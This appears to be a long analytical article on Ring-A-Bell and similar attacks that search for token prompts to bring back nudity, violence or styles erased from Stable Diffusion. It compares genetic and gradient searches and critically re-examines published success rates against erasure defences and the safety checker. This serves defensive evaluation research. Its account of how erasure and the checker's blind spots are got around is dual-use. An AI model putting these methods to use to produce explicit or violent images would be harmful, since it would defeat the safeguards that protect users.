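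The search can give up much more of the scene to match the concept, because the formula weights every number equally. A text at (0.2, 1.9, 0.3), whose first number is the value for "farm" instead of the beach, has a squared distance of 0.09. That is closer than a text at (0.5, 1.5, 0.3), which keeps the beach but has a little less car, at 0.16. The stronger the concept in the soft prompt, the more the search gains by matching the concept instead of the scene.

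There may also be no text whose embedding is very close to the target. The soft prompt is computed by arithmetic on embeddings, and no sequence of tokens has to encode to it, so even a perfect search might not find a close match.

### Why the search is hard

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens. With 16 positions to fill, there are about $10^{75}$ possible prompts, far too many to try.

Rounding the soft prompt to real tokens row by row doesn't work either, because each row of the encoder's output depends on all the tokens up to that position. There is no fixed list of output rows to look up, so the program has to run the encoder on each candidate prompt to measure how close its output is to the soft prompt.

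Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps. Zheng and Fang (2026) explain in *Beyond the Prompt* that a token's number in the vocabulary reflects how the tokenizer was built, so neighbouring numbers usually belong to unrelated words. Going from token 500 to token 501 can change the meaning as much as going to token 40,000.

Hsu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which improves many prompts at once. It starts with a population of random prompts and scores each by its distance from the target. The closest prompts become parents. Crossover builds a new prompt by taking some positions from one parent and the rest from another. In a search for a beach with a car, "sand engine lamp" and "cloud wheel shore" might produce "sand wheel shore". Mutation replaces a few tokens with random ones. The program then scores the new prompts, keeps the better ones, and repeats the process.

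Hsu and colleagues start with 200 random prompts and run 3,000 generations, with a mutation rate of 0.25 and a crossover rate of 0.5. If each generation produces 200 new prompts, the search scores 600,000 candidates, a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. It can still succeed because each generation builds on earlier prompts that scored well.

A typical weakness of genetic searches is that the population can become too uniform and settle on a mediocre answer. *MineTheGap* (2025), a genetic search for prompts that expose biases in image generators, counters this by adding new prompts from a language model during the search. On an easy test, finding prompts that produce red, blue or green images, it typically converged in four rounds.

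The other weakness is that random mutation can remove a useful token, so a higher mutation rate explores more prompts but also destroys more good ones. Zheng and Fang address this in EmbGA, a method for discovering things that a generator adds to its pictures unprompted, such as a red tie on every president. EmbGA works on the fixed vector that each token has in the encoder's input table. Crossover picks a point between the two parents' vectors, and mutation moves a vector part of the way towards that of a random token. The program then replaces the vector at each position with that of the nearest real token before scoring the prompt.

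With the same search budget, EmbGA found prompts that matched the images better than those from a genetic search on whole tokens. Zheng and Fang attribute EmbGA's stability at high mutation rates to its gentler mutation. They did not test it on Ring-A-Bell's task, but their result suggests that a better search could find closer matches for the same concept vector. When a Ring-A-Bell prompt fails, the cause may therefore be a weak search rather than a strong defence.

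### Why the prompts are unreadable

Ring-A-Bell's prompts are strings of words, word fragments and stray symbols. This is expected because the search starts from random tokens and the formula rewards only closeness to the target. Grammar doesn't improve the score, and a full sentence would use some of its tokens on words such as "a" and "of", which add little information about the picture.

Searches for harmless prompts give similar results. Wen and colleagues looked for prompts that would reproduce a given picture, and got mixtures of gibberish and informative real words. The prompt for a picture of a campfire under the stars included "milkyway" and "campfire". In another prompt, an emoji represented the trees and the colour scheme.

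*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) compared several search methods on the same kind of task. For a picture of a friendly goblin covered in moss, a search method called GCG found the token "criticalrole", the name of a web series about Dungeons & Dragons. This single token evokes a whole world of such creatures.

Of the token-search methods compared, only AutoDAN produced readable prompts. It builds a prompt one token at a time and can add a score for each token's probability under a language model. With this score, its prompts were readable and produced images closer to the originals than without it. So the gibberish results from the score the search optimizes, and a different score could produce more natural prompts.

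An unreadable prompt can still contain the concept's name. When the concept is cars, the search can select the token "car" like any other, and some of the nudity prompts that Hsu and colleagues print contain explicit words.

### Genetic search against gradients

The obvious alternative to a genetic algorithm is to use the encoder's gradients, which measure how a small change to each input number would change the distance. Hsu and colleagues compared their genetic algorithm with PeZ, Wen and colleagues' gradient method.

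A gradient step on the input vectors usually lands between tokens. If the program rounds to the nearest token after every step, small steps may never get anywhere. Imagine two tokens at 0 and 1 on a line, with each step moving the prompt 0.1 to the right. Rounding returns it to 0 every time. If the program rounds only once, at the end, the result can be much worse than the unrounded prompt it came from. PeZ keeps the unrounded prompt $\mathbf P$ throughout and uses a rounded copy to calculate the gradient:

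$$\mathbf P'=\mathrm{Proj}_E(\mathbf P),\qquad \mathbf P\leftarrow\mathbf P-\gamma\,\nabla_{\mathbf P'}L(\mathbf P')$$

$\mathrm{Proj}_E$ replaces each vector with the nearest one in the token table $E$, $L$ is the quantity to minimise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. On the line, the small moves now add up, so the rounded copy switches to the second token after about five steps.

These are the attack success rates that Hsu and colleagues report, without the safety checker:

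| Concept | Search | Unerased model | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Medium | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Genetic | 93.68% | 35.79% | 42.11% | 91.58% | 34.74% |
| Nudity | PeZ | 93.68% | 11.58% | 37.89% | 87.37% | 56.84% |
| Violence | Genetic | 96.40% | 54.00% | 19.20% | 76.40% | 80.00% |
| Violence | PeZ | 65.20% | 32.00% | 8.80% | 34.80% | 32.40% |

For nudity, the genetic search and PeZ do equally well on the unerased model, so both find prompts that carry the concept. The genetic search does better on the erased model, ESD, where it succeeds with 34 of 95 prompts and PeZ with 11. PeZ does better on the steered models. Against the negative prompt, it succeeds with 54 prompts and the genetic search with 33. Both gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the image generation.

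Hsu and colleagues conclude that the genetic algorithm excels on the more challenging defences, ESD and SLD. In their results, however, the negative prompt was the hardest defence for the genetic algorithm to beat, and PeZ did better against it by 22 percentage points. ESD and the negative prompt seemed about equally strong when tested with the genetic algorithm, but ESD seemed almost five times as hard to beat as the negative prompt when tested with PeZ.

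Nobody has explained this reversal. The comparison reports success rates but not the distance each search reached, so it doesn't show whether one found closer matches or just different ones. The searches may settle on different kinds of prompt. On the harmless task, Williams and colleagues found that PeZ tended to use many tokens related to the picture, while GCG and a simple random search relied on a few keywords and filled the rest of the prompt with unrelated tokens. They didn't test a genetic algorithm, and it isn't obvious why either kind of prompt would work better against a particular defence.

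For violence, the genetic search beats PeZ on every model, including the unerased one. On the unerased model, PeZ scores 65.20%, barely above the 60.4% that the starting prompts score with no attack, so PeZ seems to have mostly failed to put the concept into its prompts. Prompt length may be part of the reason. Hsu and colleagues set it to 77 tokens for violence, while Wen and colleagues found that PeZ's prompts gave the best pictures at 16 tokens.

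The two methods also used different amounts of computation. PeZ runs the encoder forwards and backwards once per step, while the genetic algorithm scores a population in each generation. Hsu and colleagues used the same settings for both, but the same number of steps would let the genetic search test far more candidates.

### How long should the prompt be?

Hsu and colleagues also varied the number of tokens $K$ and measured success with the genetic search:

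| Concept | Tokens | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Medium | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 8 | 14.74% | 21.05% | 87.37% | 37.89% |
| Nudity | 16 | 35.79% | 42.11% | 91.58% | 34.74% |
| Nudity | 38 | 29.47% | 32.63% | 88.42% | 28.42% |
| Nudity | 77 | 20.00% | 23.16% | 92.63% | 17.89% |
| Violence | 16 | 38.80% | 13.60% | 54.80% | 52.40% |
| Violence | 38 | 46.40% | 19.60% | 75.60% | 71.20% |
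| Violence | 77 | 54.00% | 19.20% | 76.40% | 80.00% |

For nudity, 16-token prompts worked best against ESD and SLD-Max, and shorter or longer prompts did clearly worse. Against the negative-prompt defense, eight tokens did slightly better than 16. For violence, longer prompts mostly did better, though going from 38 to 77 tokens made little difference against either SLD setting.

If the search were perfect, extra tokens should help, because they control more rows of the embedding. But they also make the search harder. At 77 tokens there are about $10^{361}$ possible prompts, and the genetic algorithm still runs for only 3,000 generations. This could explain why long prompts do worse for nudity, but then they should also do worse for violence, and they did not.

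Hsu and colleagues give a strength of 3 for this experiment, but their figures for violence at 77 tokens are identical to those they report elsewhere for a strength of 5.5. This suggests that the two concepts were tested at different strengths. Longer prompts may therefore have worked better for violence because its soft prompt was stronger, not because of the concept. Testing several lengths at several strengths for each concept would separate these explanations.

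Results from the harmless task are only partly relevant. Wen and colleagues found that longer prompts always scored higher on CLIP's measure of how well text matches a picture, but the pictures Stable Diffusion generated from them stopped improving because the longer prompts had overfit to CLIP's score. Williams and colleagues found that length had no significant effect for PeZ, GCG or random search, but they didn't test limits below eight tokens.

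Both studies used the score as a proxy for picture similarity. Williams and colleagues found that the searched prompts had higher CLIP match scores than the original prompts, but produced pictures less like the originals than a plain image captioner's prompts did. Ring-A-Bell has less of this problem on Stable Diffusion 1.x because it compares the kind of embeddings that the denoiser takes as input, so an exact match would give the denoiser the same input as the soft prompt. However, two texts at the same distance from the target can differ from it in different ways, and the distance doesn't show which differences affect the denoiser's output.

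### Two other objectives

JPA, the method of Ma and colleagues that builds its vector from pairs of opposites, also adds the vector to a prompt's embedding. It differs from Ring-A-Bell in how it measures closeness and in which tokens it may change:

$$\max_{p_a}\ \frac{\mathcal T(p_a)\cdot\mathcal T(p_r)}{\lVert\mathcal T(p_a)\rVert\,\lVert\mathcal T(p_r)\rVert},\qquad \mathcal T(p_r)=\mathcal T(p_t)+\lambda r$$

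$\mathcal T$ is the text encoder, $p_t$ is the starting prompt, $r$ is the concept vector, $\lambda$ is the strength, and $p_a$ is the prompt JPA searches for. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which ignores length. In the toy case, an embedding of (0.25, 0.95, 0.15) points in the same direction as the target (0.5, 1.9, 0.3), so it gets the maximum score of 1, even though its car number is no higher than that of an ordinary prompt with a car. Its squared distance from the target is 0.99, so the earlier candidate, at 0.18, would score better under Ring-A-Bell's formula. Cosine similarity depends on how large the concept is compared with everything else in the embedding.

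JPA also leaves the starting prompt in place and learns only a short prefix, for which Ma and colleagues use seven tokens. This cuts the number of possibilities to about $10^{33}$ and keeps the words that describe the scene. Unlike tokens added at the end, a prefix can influence the rows of every later word.

The drawback is that the original words sit seven places later in the new prompt than in the prompt used to compute the target. If JPA compares full tables row by row, it compares the rows of different words. Comparing single summary vectors would avoid this, but the formula doesn't specify which method Ma and colleagues use.

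To search with gradients, JPA relaxes the choice of token. Each position in the prefix holds a score $v_{ik}$ for every token $k$ in the vocabulary, and the encoder receives a blend of all the token vectors $E_k$:

$$\text{embed}[i]=\sum_{k}\frac{e^{v_{ik}}}{\sum_{h}e^{v_{ih}}}\,E_k$$

The fraction turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the weights at some position are 0.7 for "car", 0.2 for "road" and 0.1 for "sand", the encoder receives a mixture of the three. Gradient steps adjust the scores, and at the end JPA picks the token with the highest score, here "car". JPA optimises the similarity of the mixture, so the final prompt may match less well. PeZ avoids this mismatch by calculating every gradient at real tokens.

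Ma and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more alike, to compare each attack's pictures with those that an unprotected Stable Diffusion drew from the starting prompts. On ESD, JPA scored 131.11 and Ring-A-Bell 152.45. This fits the difference in design, since JPA keeps the prompt's words while Ring-A-Bell can lose the scene in favor of the concept. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the prefix, though, because the two methods also use different vectors and measures of closeness.

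MMA-Diffusion does without a concept vector. Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *MMA-Diffusion*, start with a complete description of the picture they want and search for a different string with nearly the same embedding:

$$\max_{p_{\text{adv}}}\ \cos\big(\tau_\theta(p_{\text{tar}}),\,\tau_\theta(p_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

The text encoder is $\tau_\theta$, the description is $p_{\text{tar}}$, and the string is $p_{\text{adv}}$. For example, if the description were "a red car on a beach", the search would look for other tokens that the encoder represents in the same way. The search starts from random tokens and uses gradients to shortlist replacements at each position. It then scores a sample of prompts built from these replacements and keeps the best.

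This target is the embedding of a real text, the description itself, so a perfect match exists. That suits Yang and colleagues, whose main purpose is to get past filters that look for particular words. The same objective has a drawback against an erased model with an unedited encoder. A perfect match would give the denoiser the same embedding as the description, so if the erased model no longer draws the car for the description, it won't for the match either. The attack can then succeed only through imperfections in the match or gaps in the erasure. Ring-A-Bell and JPA can aim beyond the description's embedding by raising the strength.

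### What a search costs

Ma and colleagues timed several attacks on the same task. JPA was the fastest at 6.72 minutes per prompt, followed by UnlearnDiff, a white-box attack, at 26.29. QF-Attack took 55.42 minutes and Ring-A-Bell 62.50, about nine times as long as JPA. At these speeds, running the 95 nudity prompts one at a time on a single machine would take about four days with Ring-A-Bell and about eleven hours with JPA.

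JPA's speed advantage is plausible because it changes only seven tokens and takes 600 gradient steps, but the size of the gap is less certain. Ma and colleagues measured Ring-A-Bell's success rates in its "union" setting, which runs three searches per prompt and counts a success if any of them works. If the timing covers all three, a single search took about 21 minutes, roughly three times as long as JPA.

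The attacker does the computation on their own computer, and the amount doesn't grow with the number of targets because they can try each finished prompt on any number of generators.

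## How often do Ring-A-Bell's prompts succeed on erased models?

Hsu and colleagues ran their main experiment in 2023, on the versions of Stable Diffusion and the defences available then. They took prompts that tend to produce nudity or violence, used Ring-A-Bell to turn each into a new prompt, and ran both the original and new prompts on seven erased or steered models. The success rates depend on the choice of prompts and on the detectors used to classify the images.

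### The prompts

The prompts come from I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), the benchmark that Schramowski and colleagues released with SLD. They searched Lexica, a collection of prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Lexica ranks images by how close they are to the search words in CLIP's embedding space. For each keyword, the team kept the prompts that produced the top 250 images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

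I2P therefore includes prompts based on the pictures they produced, whatever their wording. Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for offensive words would let nearly all of them through.

I2P also includes estimates of how often each prompt yields inappropriate images. For nudity, Hsu and colleagues chose the 95 prompts with a nudity estimate above 50%. For violence, they chose 250 prompts with a nudity estimate below 50%, an estimate for inappropriate content above 50%, and a label for harmful prompts, presumably I2P's "hard" label, which marks prompts that mostly produce inappropriate images. These criteria don't require a prompt to be in I2P's violence category, so some of the 250 may be about self-harm or other shocking subjects.

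### The detectors

For nudity, Hsu and colleagues used NudeNet, which detects and labels exposed body parts. They counted an image as nude if NudeNet found female breasts, male or female genitalia, or the anus. Schramowski and colleagues counted only genitalia, so the same image could be a success in one paper and a failure in the other.

The success rates for violence are the share of images that Q16 classifies as inappropriate, which is a broader category than violence. Q16 is named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether the data "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". A bloody picture meets this description, but so can one that is disturbing without being violent.

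Schramowski and colleagues warn that Q16 also tends to flag unobjectionable images. They put its false-positive rate at roughly the rate they measured for SLD-Max, the strongest setting of their own defence, which was 14% on violence prompts and 9% over all categories, using Q16 and NudeNet together. When a reported violence rate is in the mid-teens, very few of the images may therefore be violent.

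Hsu and colleagues generated one image per prompt with a fixed random seed, which determines the starting noise. Each image accounts for about 1.05 percentage points of the nudity rate and 0.4 points of the violence rate. The researchers acknowledge that their detectors make mistakes but still call the results conclusive.

### Results without a safety checker

In the table, "Original" is the I2P prompt without an attack, and "Union" is Ring-A-Bell-Union, which succeeds on a prompt if any of three searches works.

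| Concept | Defence | Original | QF-Attack | Ring-A-Bell | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | ESD | 12.63% | 6.32% | 35.79% | 55.79% |
| Nudity | SLD-Max | 2.11% | 9.47% | 42.11% | 57.89% |
| Nudity | SLD-Strong | 12.63% | 13.68% | 61.05% | 86.32% |
| Nudity | SLD-Medium | 30.53% | 28.42% | 91.58% | 100% |
| Nudity | Negative prompt | 4.21% | 5.26% | 34.74% | 49.47% |
| Nudity | Concept Ablation | 58.95% | 56.84% | 89.47% | 96.84% |
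| Nudity | Forget-Me-Not | 37.89% | 37.89% | 68.42% | 94.74% |
| Violence | ESD | 42.4% | 56% | 54% | 86% |
| Violence | SLD-Max | 16% | 14.8% | 19.2% | 40.4% |
| Violence | SLD-Strong | 20.8% | 24.2% | 50% | 80.4% |
| Violence | SLD-Medium | 34% | 32.8% | 76.4% | 97.2% |
| Violence | Negative prompt | 28% | 24.8% | 80% | 94.8% |
| Violence | Concept Ablation | 62% | 58.4% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Violence | Forget-Me-Not | 50.4% | 53.6% | 79.6% | 98.8% |

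Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced nudity far more often than the original prompts on every defence. The count rose from 12 to 34 of 95 images on ESD, and from 2 to 40 on SLD-Max. Schramowski and colleagues had written that settings as strong as SLD-Max could reduce inappropriate content to zero, though with larger changes to the image. This was nearly true for the original prompts but not for Ring-A-Bell's.

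Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell from 91.58% against SLD-Medium to 42.11% against the stronger SLD-Max. SLD-Max corrects the image from the first step and in more places than SLD-Medium does.

The negative prompt blocked nudity much better than SLD-Medium, even before any attack. Schramowski and colleagues had found the two about equal, with 18% and 19% inappropriate images across all of I2P. The results probably differ because Schramowski's team used one general list of unwanted content for all seven categories, whereas the negative prompt Hsu and colleagues wrote contained only words for nudity.

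The rates for Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not are less meaningful. Concept Ablation produced nudity more often than the unerased model on the original prompts (58.95% against 52.63%), so there was no erasure for an attack to undo. Hsu and colleagues say that neither method effectively removes nudity or violence and that they included both for completeness.

The violence results are weaker on two of the defences. On SLD-Max, Ring-A-Bell succeeded with 48 of 250 prompts, compared with 40 for the original prompts. Chance could easily produce this difference, and both rates are close to Q16's false-positive rate. On ESD, Ring-A-Bell raised the rate by 11.6 points but did slightly worse than QF-Attack, with 135 images against 140. ESD had also removed much less violence than nudity, cutting the rate on the original prompts from 60.4% to 42.4% for violence and from 52.63% to 12.63% for nudity.

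Hsu and colleagues report that the attack raises the success rate by more than 30% for most concept removal methods. The figure is in percentage points and refers to a single setting. The rise exceeds 30 points for three of the seven defences on violence and for six of the seven on nudity, though three of those six pass the mark by less than one image. The nudity rate also rose by 41 points on the unerased model, so a rise on an erased model is not due only to recovering the erased concept.

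Ring-A-Bell also tested several prompt lengths, numbers of prompt pairs and search methods on the same 95 nudity prompts, and the setting used for its main results had the highest success rate on ESD in each comparison. Choosing a setting on the prompts used for the final score tends to make that score a little too high. The paper did not do the same for violence, where 20 pairs instead of 30, or a strength of 5 instead of 5.5, would have given a higher rate on ESD.

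### How good a baseline is QF-Attack?

Zhuang and colleagues built QF-Attack to remove content, so Hsu and colleagues had to use it in reverse. For nudity, they set it to remove words about clothing. This barely worked. In the table's 14 rows, QF-Attack did worse than the original prompts in seven, better in six and equally well in one. Most of the differences are small, the exception being violence on ESD, where QF-Attack raised the rate by 13.6 points. Hsu and colleagues do not explain why. One of the figures must also be wrong, because 24.2% is not a possible share of 250 images (60 images would be 24.0% and 61 would be 24.4%).

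QF-Attack also adds only its five characters to the prompt, whereas Ring-A-Bell replaces the whole prompt. And QF-Attack has little to remove when a prompt doesn't mention clothing. Because the comparison changes several things at once, Ring-A-Bell's large lead isn't evidence that averaging the differences is better than voting on their signs.

A better baseline would be Ring-A-Bell's own search with the concept vector's strength set to zero, so that it only looks for new tokens whose embedding is close to the original prompt's. Comparing this baseline with the full attack would show how much of the success comes from the concept vector and how much from rewording the prompt.

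### Three tries instead of one

For nudity, Ring-A-Bell-Union combines the main setting, which uses 16 tokens at a strength of 3, with two searches for 77-token prompts at strengths of 2 and 2.5. For violence, it combines three searches for 77-token prompts, at strengths of 5.5, 5 and 4.5. Hsu and colleagues took the idea of combining searches from Chin and colleagues, who reported P4D's results this way.

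Union results are useful for estimating what a persistent attacker could do, since nothing limits an attacker to one prompt. But they aren't comparable with the "Original" column, which gives each prompt one try. Suppose each original prompt got three independent images on ESD, with the same 12.63% chance of nudity every time. The share of prompts with at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.1263)^3\approx 33\%$$

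This is an upper estimate, because some prompts succeed more often than others, which makes repeated tries less helpful. The union rate of 55.79% is well above it. For violence on ESD, however, the same calculation gives 81%, close to the union rate of 86%, so most of the apparent advantage there may come from having three tries.

Extra tries also give the detector more chances to wrongly flag a harmless image. If Q16 wrongly flagged 14% of harmless images, it would flag at least one of three independent harmless images about 36% of the time. For comparison, Ring-A-Bell-Union's success rate for violence on SLD-Max is 40.4%.

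Strength made less difference than the extra tries, at least within the ranges Hsu and colleagues tested. For nudity with 38 tokens, the rate on ESD ranged from 24.21% to 31.58% as they varied the strength from 2 to 3.5. There was no clear trend, and the lowest strength gave the highest rate. For violence, raising the strength from 4 to 5.5 increased the rate from 66% to 80% against the negative prompt and from 36.4% to 50% against SLD-Strong. On ESD, the rate peaked at 59.2% with a strength of 5.

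### Adding the safety checker

Hsu and colleagues also tested a stricter defence that combined each of the seven methods with Stable Diffusion's safety checker. A success now required an image that the detector flagged and the checker let through. These are the rates for Ring-A-Bell in its single setting:

| Defence | Nudity, no checker | Nudity, checker | Violence, no checker | Violence, checker |
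|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 35.79% | 9.47% | 54% | 49.2% |
| SLD-Max | 42.11% | 7.37% | 19.2% | 18% |
| SLD-Strong | 61.05% | 12.63% | 50% | 44% |
| SLD-Medium | 91.58% | 35.79% | 76.4% | 68.4% |
| Negative prompt | 34.74% | 8.42% | 80% | 68% |
| Concept Ablation | 89.47% | 37.89% | 97.6% | 85.2% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 68.42% | 28.42% | 79.6% | 74.4% |

The checker stopped 58% to 83% of the successful nudity images, depending on the defence, but only 6% to 15% of the violent ones.

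This is because the checker doesn't look for violence. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, used the public code to work out how it operates. The checker encodes each finished image with CLIP's image encoder and compares the result with 17 fixed vectors, each the CLIP text embedding of an unwanted concept. If the similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold, the program replaces the image with a black one.

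The developers published the 17 vectors but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues encoded a long list of candidate words and found exact matches for 15 of the vectors and nearly perfect ones for the other two. All 17 concepts were sexual. Three further vectors, which make the checker stricter when an image is close to them, stood for depictions of children. None of the concepts covered violence or gore, and the checker blocked no violent images in the researchers' tests.

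The checker still blocked a few of Ring-A-Bell's violent images, probably for two reasons. Some may also have contained nudity, since the selection criteria allowed prompts with an expected nudity rate of up to 50% in I2P. Others may have been false alarms. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports that the checker blacked out 4,620 images, or 1.76% of the dataset, including some for the term "System Clock".

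For nudity, Ring-A-Bell has a much smaller advantage over the original prompts when erasure is combined with the checker. On ESD, 9 of its 95 prompts got through, compared with 5 of the original prompts. The counts were 8 and 2 on the negative-prompt defence, and 7 and 2 on SLD-Max. The difference is still large on SLD-Medium, with 34 images against 3. Ring-A-Bell-Union did better, with 21 successes on ESD, 15 on SLD-Max and 55 on SLD-Medium.

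Ring-A-Bell's search did not use the checker. The vector makes the concept stronger, which for nudity should make the image easier for the checker to recognise. This may explain why the checker blocked so many images.

### Cars and Van Gogh

Hsu and colleagues also tested two harmless concepts, but they show the results only as pictures. For cars, they used a version of ESD that its developers had released with cars already erased. This model generated no cars from prompts that had produced them in the unerased model, but it did generate cars from the prompts that Ring-A-Bell derived from them.

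Ring-A-Bell tested ESD, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not on Van Gogh's style, using the released versions of the first two and training the third from its public code. All three removed the style when given the original prompts, and Ring-A-Bell's prompts restored it in each. Both tests used 38 tokens.

Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not had not removed nudity in the main experiment, so the success rates for nudity are weak evidence of whether Ring-A-Bell can undo their edits. The Van Gogh test is better evidence because the erasure worked, and the attack still brought the style back in the pictures shown.

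But a few pictures can't show how often this happens, and Hsu and colleagues don't report how many prompts they tried or how they chose the examples. They could easily have measured a success rate for cars with an ordinary object detector. Style is harder to score automatically, but people could have judged the pictures without knowing which prompt produced them. Success rates would have been especially useful here because ESD and Concept Ablation had their clearest successes on styles and objects, and because Q16's false alarms wouldn't affect a count of cars.

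### P4D, an attack that uses the erased model

In an appendix, Hsu and colleagues compared Ring-A-Bell with P4D, a white-box attack by Chin and colleagues, on the 95 nudity prompts. They ran the P4D-N variant from its official code, with 16 tokens and the same random seed as Ring-A-Bell.

The two attacks were tested with different nudity detection methods. Chin and colleagues used a NudeNet classifier that scores how unsafe the whole image is, and counted anything above 0.45 as nudity. Hsu and colleagues used the NudeNet detector with the four body parts. They consider their criterion stricter, and show an image that P4D's classifier flags but they regard as generally safe.

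The Ring-A-Bell paper reports results under both criteria, but the table's row labels appear to be swapped. According to the text, P4D's rates fall sharply under the stricter criterion, and Ring-A-Bell wins on three of the five defences under P4D's own criterion. In the table, however, Ring-A-Bell wins on all five in the row labelled "P4D Metric", and its figures in that row are identical to those in the main experiment, which used the stricter criterion.

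Swapping them back leaves another problem. The other row should then contain results under P4D's looser criterion, but its Ring-A-Bell figures are identical to the Union rates in the main experiment, which also used the stricter criterion. A different detector would be very unlikely to give exactly the same five percentages. Hsu and colleagues may have copied the wrong figures into the row, or compared three tries of Ring-A-Bell with P4D under a criterion other than the one in the label. Either way, no reliable figures support the claim that Ring-A-Bell wins on three of five defences under P4D's criterion.

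The published paper doesn't answer the question. In the main text of the ICLR version, Hsu and colleagues say only that they left P4D out of the baselines because it can't attack online services.

The row that matches the main experiment is still usable. The table below combines it with the original prompts and with SneakyPrompt, another attack that Hsu and colleagues tested on nudity:

| Defence | Original | P4D | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell |
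|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.63% | 21.05% | 12.63% | 35.79% |
| SLD-Max | 2.11% | 12.63% | 3.16% | 42.11% |
| SLD-Strong | 12.63% | 10.53% | 7.37% | 61.05% |
| SLD-Medium | 30.53% | 28.42% | 27.37% | 91.58% |
| Negative prompt | 4.21% | 2.11% | not tested | 34.74% |

It would be surprising if an attack without access to the erased model were this much better than one that uses its weights. P4D did slightly worse than the original prompts on three of the five defences, which suggests that something in this run didn't suit it. One possible cause is the prompt length, which Hsu and colleagues fixed at 16 tokens, the length that worked best for Ring-A-Bell on nudity. Ring-A-Bell beat this run of P4D, but a white-box attack with well-chosen settings could do better.

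### SneakyPrompt, an attack on filters

SneakyPrompt, also from 2023, tries to get a prompt past a service's safety filter by replacing the sensitive words. It improves its choices with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward. The reward depends on whether the filter lets the prompt through and how well the picture matches the original request according to CLIP. Hsu and colleagues ran the official code with its default limit of 60 queries.

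SneakyPrompt's success rates are about the same as those of the original prompts, and on ESD both are 12.63%. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's goal, which is to get past a safety filter. An erased model usually draws a harmless picture even when the prompt contains sensitive words. The filter passes that picture, so SneakyPrompt counts the prompt as a success and stops searching.

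This explanation leaves out the second part of the reward, which should favour pictures that contain what the prompt asks for. But a picture can match most of a prompt without the erased concept. If a prompt asks for a car on a beach at sunset, a picture of the beach at sunset without the car may still reach the CLIP score of 0.26 at which the search stops by default. Hsu and colleagues don't report how many queries SneakyPrompt used or what scores its pictures got, which would show whether it stopped early.

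## How much of that success comes from recovering the erased concept?

Ring-A-Bell's prompts also raise success rates on the unerased Stable Diffusion, where there is no erased concept to recover. The nudity rate rose from 52.63% to 93.68% and the violence rate from 60.4% to 96.4%. The new prompts must therefore express the concept more strongly than the originals did. Stronger prompts will also get more through a defence that weakens a concept without fully removing it, so a higher success rate on an erased model doesn't by itself show that the attack has found a way around the erasure.

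### Dividing by the unerased model

A simple correction is to divide each defended model's rate by the unerased model's rate on the same prompts. If the unerased model draws a car in 80 of 100 images and the erased model in 20, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 0 means that the defence blocked everything, and 1 means that it made no difference. Hsu and colleagues don't report these ratios. The ones below come from dividing their published rates for the single setting, without the safety checker:

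| Defence | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| SLD-Max | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| SLD-Strong | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| SLD-Medium | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Negative prompt | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Concept Ablation | 1.12 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

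For nudity, the ratios rise on ESD, the negative prompt and all three SLD settings. They would stay the same if the attack only strengthened the request and each defence kept blocking the same share of what the unerased model draws. ESD went from 12.63% to 35.79%, whereas a constant ratio would have taken it to about 22%. SLD-Max reached 42.11%, compared with about 4% at a constant ratio.

For violence, the ratio falls on ESD. If ESD had still let through 70% of what the unerased model drew, Ring-A-Bell would have scored about 68% there, but it scored 54%. ESD therefore blocked a larger share of the attack's images than of the images from the original prompts, so the attack's gain of 11.6 points on ESD is no evidence that it recovered the erased concept. The ratio rises most clearly for the negative prompt, from 0.46 to 0.83.

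The ratios for Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not hardly change, except that Concept Ablation starts above 1 for nudity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the edited model can draw the concept for a prompt where the unerased model happens not to.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. The nudity ratios on ESD come from 12 successes against 50 before the attack and 34 against 89 after it. If we treat these as independent samples, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.14 to 0.42 before and 0.29 to 0.50 after. These overlap, so the rise on ESD might not be real. The rises on SLD-Max and the negative prompt are too large to be due to chance.

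### Why a rising ratio can mislead

A stronger request alone can also raise the ratio. Suppose the prominence of the car in a model's pictures is evenly spread from 0 to 10, and a detector flags any picture above 5. The unerased model scores 50%. An erasure that lowers the prominence by 4 leaves only the pictures that started above 9, which is 10%, so the ratio is 0.2. Now suppose an attack raises the prominence by 4 in both models. The unerased model scores 90% and the erased model 50%, so the ratio rises to 0.56, even though the erasure still lowers the prominence by 4 in every picture. The ratio rises because both scores gain 40 percentage points, which is a larger proportional increase from 10% than from 50%.

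Odds, the number of successes per failure, avoid this problem in the example. They rise ninefold on both models, from 1 to 9 on the unerased model and from 1/9 to 1 on the erased one. In Hsu and colleagues' results for nudity, the odds rose thirteenfold on the unerased model, about twelvefold on the negative prompt and elevenfold on SLD-Strong, so a stronger request could explain the last two rises. On ESD, the odds rose less than fourfold.

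Only SLD-Medium and SLD-Max had larger rises than the unerased model, at about 25-fold and 34-fold. The SLD-Max figure depends on two successes among the original prompts. With five, the rise would also have been thirteenfold.

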